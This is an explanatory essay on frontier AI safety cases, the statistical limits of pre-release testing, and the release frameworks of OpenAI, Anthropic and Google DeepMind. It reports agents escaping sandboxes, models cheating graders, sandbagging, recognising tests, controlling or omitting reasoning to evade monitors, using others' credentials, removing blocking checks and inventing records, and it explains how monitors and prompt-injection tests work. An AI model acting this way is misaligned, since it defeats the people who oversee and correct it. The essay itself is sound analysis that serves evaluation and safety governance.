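OpenAI has begun to apply the idea before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that the rule also applies to starting a run and that OpenAI was putting the guidelines into effect internally.

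The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The alignment measures are meant to keep training from rewarding bad behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, agents and staff would check training tasks for flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating, and developers would adjust the graders to penalise attempts to cheat. Developers would also track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and set levels of recognition that would block progress. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read it.

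To test containment, teams would use versions of the model saved during training to repeatedly attack the sandboxes and their host systems. They would also attack any service the model might reach, such as the kind of package service through which agents escaped in July. Records of the agents' actions would go into storage that no one can overwrite.

Monitors would have to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, even if that meant some false alarms. If no one acknowledged a priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

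Under the guidelines, another member of the team also writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each has a veto. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

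The automatic pause would not have stopped the ExploitGym test on 27 June, because staff did respond to that alert. 卜 reports a more relevant rule, which requires OpenAI to start its plan for pausing all affected training runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case (in effect, a defeater), such as a new security flaw. If this rule had existed in July and covered tests as well as training, the administrator-level compromise that responders found on 5 July should have triggered it.

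OpenAI admits that it can't yet meet its own standard of safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star." It says they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so a training run that satisfied all of them could still produce a model unfit for release. OpenAI would have to catch that in the reviews it now requires before internal and external deployment.

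In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thinks that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. But he doubts that completing every item would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he is wary of relying on a list of risks. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. This seems right for a trustworthiness argument, because the attempt is evidence against trusting the model even when the safeguards work.

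All three people with a veto are senior managers at the company. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

Much also depends on whether employees feel free to write honest dissents. Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, had co-led its safety cases programme. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and they dispute this. The company also says it agrees with the letter's recommendations. Outsiders can't settle why OpenAI dismissed the three, but employees who fear for their jobs may write weaker dissents.

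### What safety engineers find missing

The York researchers accept that safety cases could be useful for frontier AI, but in March 2026 they criticized AI researchers for borrowing the name and prestige of safety cases without much of the practice. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep revising it until they take the system out of service. Work on AI safety cases has concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model.

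Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace. Engineers trust an aircraft mainly because of decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, rather than because its test flights didn't crash. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are one step among many. Many AI safety cases, by contrast, argue that a model is safe because its developer looked for problems at the end of development and didn't find any.

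A fuller case would include earlier choices, such as whether to change the training data so that a model learns less about biological weapons, or whether to build a new kind of model whose reasoning is harder to read. It would also cover the developer's organisation. The York researchers criticise a suggestion that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for less capable systems, and argue that the need for a safe organisation grows with capability. The July incident supports their argument, since what some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board didn't reach the people who needed it.

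The record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI if AI developers don't adopt the established methods. That record is also less certain than the comparison with nuclear power implies. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

Defenders of the AI work can reply that it never ruled out a longer process. Buhl and colleagues note that in some settings developers write a case before building the system and update it throughout the system's life, and they suggest using safety cases for decisions about training. OpenAI's September guidelines require a case during training, which also answers part of the objection. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, and by then the model has already learned much of what it knows. The York researchers also object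 to splitting a case by stage, because a choice at one stage can create a danger at another.

### Arguing backwards from the answer

A developer that has already planned a release may choose evidence that supports it. If the payments company had only wanted permission to use the agent, it could have stopped after the first test of its reviewers. Its case would have been wrong, but it would have looked complete because it had a precise limit, three sub-claims and a calculation.

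Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Earlier critics cited by Buhl and colleagues warned that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Among AI researchers, Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case.

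Feakins and colleagues reply that these criticisms apply to safety cases done badly. A safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and British military practice, which Bowen and colleagues cite, requires continued reassessment after a system enters service. This answers the objection to the method, but a developer under commercial pressure may well apply it poorly.

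As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The York researchers are sceptical, because the British Ministry of Defence examined and rejected risk cases, and because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. OpenAI's written dissent resembles a small risk case. It could correct for wishful thinking if its author has enough time and access to run new tests, as the engineer at the payments company did. A dissent based only on reading the safety case would probably have missed the 30% failure rate.

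Someone can also approve a sound document without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues see this as a growing risk, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can now write arguments that appear coherent. They propose requiring decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. A board member at the payments company, for instance, should be able to work out what happens if the reviewers' catch rate falls to 70%. The researchers devised such tests but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

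The most basic objection is that no one can yet write a full and correct safety case for the most advanced systems, as the UK AI Security Institute itself has said. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. They reply that writing the argument down still helps people find its flaws and see what happens when the evidence changes.

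An incomplete case can also show how far a developer should narrow a deployment until the evidence is sufficient. The payments company could start with 25 engineers. A frontier developer can similarly release a model to selected partners first, but it loses this option once it opens the model to the public.

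## How much can testing before release prove?

Testing can show that a model rarely fails in situations like those in the tests, but not that failures are rare enough to ignore once people use the model millions of times a day. Several features of AI weaken the evidence further.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run it *n* times without seeing a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies this equation:

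(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is therefore about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 uses. At 100 million uses a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million trials without a failure.

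If testers see failures, the bound is higher. With two failures, it is about 6.3/*n*. The payments company in the previous section found two harmful changes in 20,000, so its true rate could be about three times its estimate. Its smaller deployment left roughly that much margin.

OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the model's release, saying that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

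### Lessons from critical software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into this limit long before modern AI. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that the dependability required of critical software is often close to the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, traced the paper to requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) also considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software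 goes into operation.

The best-known calculation for driverless cars comes from Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. A developer would have to drive the cars 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The 3/*n* rule, which divides 3 by the number of failure-free miles to get the highest plausible failure rate, gives the same figure. Driving that far would take a hundred cars about 12 and a half years at 25 miles an hour, day and night. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide sufficient evidence of safety.

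The software requirement is an absolute limit, chosen because a failure would be so serious, while the figure for cars is roughly the death rate of American drivers, a risk that people already accept. Many uses of AI have no such human benchmark.

The calculations also share some favourable assumptions: that no failure occurs during the test, that each hour or mile carries the same independent risk, and that test conditions match real use. Engineers must notice every failure, which is easy with a fatal crash, and leave the system unchanged, since a new version has no record of its own.

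AI developers can test faster than car makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A test with 275 million short prompts would be expensive, but it wouldn't take 12 years. The bigger problem is that the other assumptions often fail.

### Use that differs from the tests

A small gap in what the tests cover can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose 10,000 trials without a failure represent 99% of what people do with a model, and the other 1% is unlike anything in the tests. The model could fail every time in that 1%, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate is about 1.03%, not 0.03%. Running a million more trials of the same kind would only lower the bound to about 1%.

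Attackers look for these gaps, and they can keep trying until something works. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside material. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 3% of the time. But when the security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its own contests, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%. This was much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0%, but nearly three times the rate calculated from OpenAI's internal tests.

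The wording of a task can also change the result. When testers in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation told Astra that anything not on a list was out of scope, it attacked outside targets much less often than under the original wording, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Both results are correct, but a company that wants to use the model needs to know which wording is closer to what its staff will write.

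### Ability that testers fail to draw out

Testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time. If a model fails 50 hacking exercises, the 3/*n* rule puts its success rate on similar exercises below 6%, but only with the same prompts and tools. After release, thousands of people can spend months looking for better ones.

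Developers sometimes admit that they haven't drawn out a model's full ability. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company considered the model so "under-elicited" on this test that it undermined confidence in the result, and that the company had no alternative test.

Testers can also disagree about the same model. On OpenAI's biological tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at one level of difficulty and slightly better at a higher one. According to thezvi, outside testers at Sequitur Research found large improvements, while those at SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions. He suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and sandbagged (deliberately underperformed). Differences between the tests, or in how hard each group worked to bring out the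 model's ability, could also explain the results.

When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. This shows that the model is able to sandbag, but not that it would do so without being asked. Anthropic has looked for sandbagging by having a model review a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities. This review can detect sandbagging only if the tested model reveals it in the transcript. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag regularly without ever mentioning it, but this assumption becomes less reliable as models gain control over what they write.

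### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was already a concern in September 2025, when OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* described a joint study with Apollo Research. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But rare, serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might have come from the models recognising the tests.

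Newer models recognise tests more often. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published around the start of December 2026, explains that they are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade site Forkast. OpenAI acknowledged, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Ivanov, a forum commentator, notes that Apollo gave evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

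A study published by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen on 3 November compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings with how they behaved in roughly similar situations, taken from anonymised records of the company's coding product. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Even so, all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

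Part of the difference seems to come from what the models thought the test was measuring. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. A model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick will presumably ignore it. The study covers only six models and matches test cases to real ones only approximately.

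Awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin. The tests are still somewhat useful for comparing models, because models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

Clean runs are harder to interpret. Suppose a model recognises 83.7% of 10,000 tests, the highest share in the study, and its behaviour in those tests is not evidence of how it behaves in real use. That leaves only about 1,630 informative trials, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.03% to 0.18%. The bound would be higher still if the model recognised some tests without mentioning it.

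Researchers also struggle to establish what a model believes. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how its developers grade, reward or monitor it. By the end of a stage of training, one experimental model's metagaming had become so elaborate that OpenAI and Apollo found it difficult to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

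### Reasoning that reveals less

Testers rely heavily on models' written reasoning to find misbehaviour and to judge whether a model has recognised a test. If graders notice only a share *d* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no observed failures rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). With 10,000 trials and graders who notice one failure in five, it rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. If a model can completely hide one kind of failure, a clean run provides no evidence of how often that failure occurs.

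OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express reports results from more than 13,000 tasks that tested this control. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed instructions to change how it reasoned 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 hardly ever (1.7%). At the highest reasoning settings, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only actions and no written reasoning.

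When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. The company hasn't seen evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. These findings don't show that Astra tends to hide misbehaviour, but they make a clean record less convincing.

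This affects how to read one of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence for Astra's alignment. The company simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found about 53% fewer signs of more serious misbehaviour than with Sol. It looked for these signs in the model's written reasoning, so Astra may have behaved better, or it may have written less about what it was doing. At least part of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests that check a model's actions, such as whether it attacks a planted target.

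Monitoring actions may partly make up for the loss. According to Forkast, monitors that see only a model's actions caught Astra's misbehaviour more reliably than Sol's. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, but monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. However, an action may look harmless unless the monitor knows why the model took it. For example, a model could delete a log file as routine tidying or to hide what it had done.

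### Tests that have become too easy

A test of dangerous ability is most useful when the model fails part of it. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could no longer measure how far the model's ability extended. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Using new flaws reduces that risk, but with only 20 of them, each one counts for five percentage points of the score.

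High scores on safety tests are ambiguous in another way. OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models do so well on them. The models may have become more secure, or the attacks in the tests may have become outdated. Gray Swan's results suggest both are true, since Astra improved greatly but was still vulnerable to newer attacks.

When tests can no longer show how capable a model is, people have to rely more on judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's cyber tests in February 2026. According to thezvi, Anthropic also couldn't use its usual tests to rule out that the model had reached a higher threshold for autonomous AI research, so it relied on a survey of its employees instead. Employees who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that tests miss, but their company wants to release it, and outsiders can't repeat their experience.

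### Rebuilding tests from recorded use

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from what people have already asked. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes identifying information and the old model's last answer, and has the new model write that answer instead. Graders then count how often the new model misbehaves, which gives a forecast of its behavior after release. OpenAI can later compare this forecast with real use, which few other safety tests allow.

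OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations in this way, tracking 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 before release. Across the models it studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 cases in 100,000 might mean 10 in reality. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The method would also have revealed a new kind of cheating before release, in which a model used its browser as a calculator while claiming to search the web.

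The simulated conversations are hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled as tests, but it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change things. A new model repeating an old task with real tools could delete someone's files, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. The imitation was poor at first, but after OpenAI gave the imitating model a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses, an automated judge could barely tell the simulated runs from real ones. The company still warned in December that inconsistencies in simulated responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested, and that more capable models are better at noticing them.

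The method doesn't work for rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would still happen nearly 500 times a day. Past conversations also can't show what people will ask a more capable model.

The records are also private, so outsiders can't use them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined whether public conversations could take their place. In OpenAI's tests, forecasts from 100,000 public conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own recent data. This is accurate enough for an outside evaluator to notice a large change in behaviour, but probably not a small one.

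### Inspecting a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity might show something that its written reasoning leaves out, such as that it has recognised a test. OpenAI already uses small classifiers that read this activity as part of its monitoring, and is studying the method as an alternative to reading the model's reasoning. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will examine those of some OpenAI models in a pilot assessment agreed in November, according to thezvi.

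So far, this kind of inspection can support other evidence but can't replace it. To train a classifier to detect deception, researchers need examples in which they know the model was deceptive, and deception in an artificial exercise may look different inside the model from deception in real work. A classifier also makes mistakes. If it misses 30% of known cases, a negative result is weak evidence that the model isn't being deceptive, and it may miss a larger share of the cases nobody has thought of. Inspection would be much more powerful if researchers understood a model's computations well enough to know they hadn't overlooked anything, but they don't yet.

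### Searching for failures and learning from incidents

Random testing is inefficient for finding a failure that occurs once in ten million uses, so developers also search for such failures deliberately. OpenAI gives auditing agents extensive computing power to provoke another model into misbehaving. The auditors can change the task, watch what the model does and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user.

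When an auditor searches for a failure by making it far more likely than it would be in ordinary use, the search can prove that the failure is possible, but it can't show how often it would happen. If the search finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on the auditor's skill.

Incident records show failures that happened in real work, including some that nobody would have thought to test for. Developers can turn these failures into new tests. But the records contain only what someone noticed and reported. To calculate a failure rate, a developer needs to know how many tasks the model completed as well as how many went wrong.

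### What staged release can and can't teach

A developer that releases a model gradually can learn from how people use it for their own purposes, with their own data and software. Users give unclear instructions, combine tools in unexpected ways and leave agents running for days. They also change their habits as they come to trust the model, and recordings of earlier use can't capture that change.

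OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built tests from those failures. OpenAI reported that when the model did better on these tests, its behaviour in real use also became safer.

A developer can use the same 3/*n* rule to judge how quickly to expand a model's release. If the model has had *n* uses without a failure and the next stage will have *m* uses, the upper bound for that stage is about 3*m*/*n* failures.

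| Size of next stage compared with all use so far | Failures the 95% bound still allows |
|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 30 |
| The same size | 3 |
| One-tenth | 0.3 |
| One three-hundredth | 0.01 |

A tenfold increase is reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes gets a shop's opening hours wrong, because thirty mistakes would do little damage and the developer could fix the fault before the next stage.

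The table's figures are optimistic, however, because they rely on later users resembling earlier ones. Trusted partners are less likely than the public to misuse a model, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence of how well the model's safeguards will withstand attackers. Safeguards can also hide what the model would have done without them. And a model that was concealing its real aims might behave well until it had more access.

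Staged release also works only if the developer notices a failure in time and can undo it, or at least stop it from happening again. A mistaken purchase usually meets these conditions, but help with a biological weapon doesn't, because the user won't report it and the harm may appear months later, outside the developer's records. If an agent copies its own weights to outside computers, the developer can't recall the copies. Both failures could harm people who never chose to use the model. OpenAI accepts that some failures are too consequential to risk in deployment.

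For harms this serious, expanding use slowly doesn't help much. If people would accept no more than 0.01 expected failures in the next stage, a year of use without a failure would justify only about 29 more hours at the same level of use.

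## How do developers decide whether to release a model?

Developers make this decision themselves, under safety frameworks that they write and can change. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic withheld or delayed several models on safety grounds, so the procedure can stop a release. But the same company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

### From capability threshold to system card

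Developers first choose which dangers to measure. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks abilities that could help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the danger could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

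The framework describes a High and a Critical threshold for each danger. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

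Developers next evaluate the model, starting with automated tests that are quick to run. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains that some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. Staff then consider evidence that takes longer to gather, such as expert red-teaming and outside tests, and make what the company calls a holistic judgement. If they can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI may treat it as having done so.

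The result determines which safeguards the model needs. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends their type and strength. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning outdated.

The public usually sees the evidence in a system card when the model launches, which is too late to influence the decision. A system card can still expose problems that a company would rather not advertise. For example, GPT-6 Astra's card described simulated attacks that the launch announcement left out. But the developer writes the card and decides how much detail to include.

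OpenAI's two frameworks also define severe harm differently. The Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model that might contribute to 200 deaths would be a severe risk under that document but not under the Preparedness Framework.

Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has required safety reviews between stages. Reviewers consider whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, according to the company's account of 18 November. Moving from research to internal use is a large step, because staff can then let the model use the wider internet, company messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine these decisions, so it isn't clear that the group examines all of them.

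Commercial pressure can shorten any of these steps. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had considerably cut the time for safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Even when automation speeds up a test, people still need time to interpret unexpected results.

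### Three frameworks compared

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* follow a similar sequence, but they differ from OpenAI's frameworks in who decides and in what the company promises to do if its safeguards aren't good enough.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger safeguards | High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and other dangers |
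| Whether they apply before internal deployment | Yes at Critical, and for large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity; since July's breach, a review before any internal use | Partly: the company analyses the risks of its most dangerous internal models, but may publish this after deployment | For large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Who can overrule the safety reviewers | Senior management | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together | A company governance body judges whether the safety case is adequate |
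| What happens if safeguards fall short | No release; at Critical, development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise the company may choose to | No general release until the governance body accepts the safety case |

Even where the companies track the same danger, their thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research includes a model that lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, or if models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice. The changes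 may well have made the threshold more sensible, but they also show how much freedom a company has to change its own threshold.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although several of the year's most difficult release decisions arose from models' cyber abilities. The company can still restrict a model because of these abilities, but the policy doesn't define the point at which it must.

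Anthropic's written policy gives its safety official more power than OpenAI's gives its advisers. OpenAI's managers can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, whereas a risk report at Anthropic needs approval from both the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

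Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review. The reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, normally after the two executives have decided, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

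### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. The company divided its old commitments into plans that it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it no longer promises to follow if other developers don't.

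Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company conceded that this hadn't yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay covers only models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and it doesn't yet match them. The policy contains no promise for what seems to be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic (2026) clarified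 in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but the clarification doesn't commit it to pausing.

Supporters point out that Anthropic didn't lower any of its current safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes this point and notes that Anthropic also added risk reports and a public list of safety goals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person at Anthropic who led the rewrite argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. But the essay accepts that people could easily have taken the old policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

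The main objection is that a promise that depends on competitors may never take effect. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls another of Anthropic's conditional offers to slow down, made in June, "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The same criticism applies to the promise to match competitors' safeguards, since a single careless company would release Anthropic from it.

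Anthropic's reasoning also becomes dangerous if everyone adopts it. Suppose four companies offer models that are equally useful to a criminal. Each can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would make little difference, because the criminal would use another. All four models then stay on sale, although withdrawing them together would remove the danger. OpenAI has had a similar provision since April 2025, which allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk doesn't increase.

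Requiring the board and the trust to approve such arguments is a sensible precaution, and so is Anthropic's promise to admit when the risk is high in absolute terms. Neither solves the problem, so the company also wants outside bodies to set and enforce standards for all frontier developers.

The old promise was also flexible, because Anthropic could change what counted as adequate. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, and it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard the same month. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help through a universal jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but accepting it just before a launch also suited the company.

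### The release decisions of 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can complete more than doubles in four months, which suggests how large a sacrifice this was.

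Nothing in the new policy appears to have required Anthropic to hold the model back, so this is some evidence that it will do so voluntarily. Outsiders had partial evidence about the model, including METR's measurement of its time horizon. That measurement tested the model's ability and didn't assess whether 50 organisations was the right number or when wider access would be safe.

Access to Claude Fable 5 stopped for about 18 days after its public release. A suspension can't undo any harm done before it began. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its public tests, which is useful evidence about the model's safeguards, but the tests didn't cover the decisions to suspend and restore access.

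GPT-6 Astra was the first serious test of OpenAI's Critical threshold. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold in cybersecurity, but stressed that this finding was preliminary. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment. In September OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level and released it but withheld its strongest cyber functions.

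The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new requirements, while many other workloads stayed paused. This was arguably within the rules, since OpenAI hadn't yet classified the model as Critical. But OpenAI also decides when to classify a model as Critical and which safeguards are enough to end a halt. The rule therefore gives OpenAI a strong reason to improve its safeguards first, but it doesn't give anyone else the power to keep development stopped.

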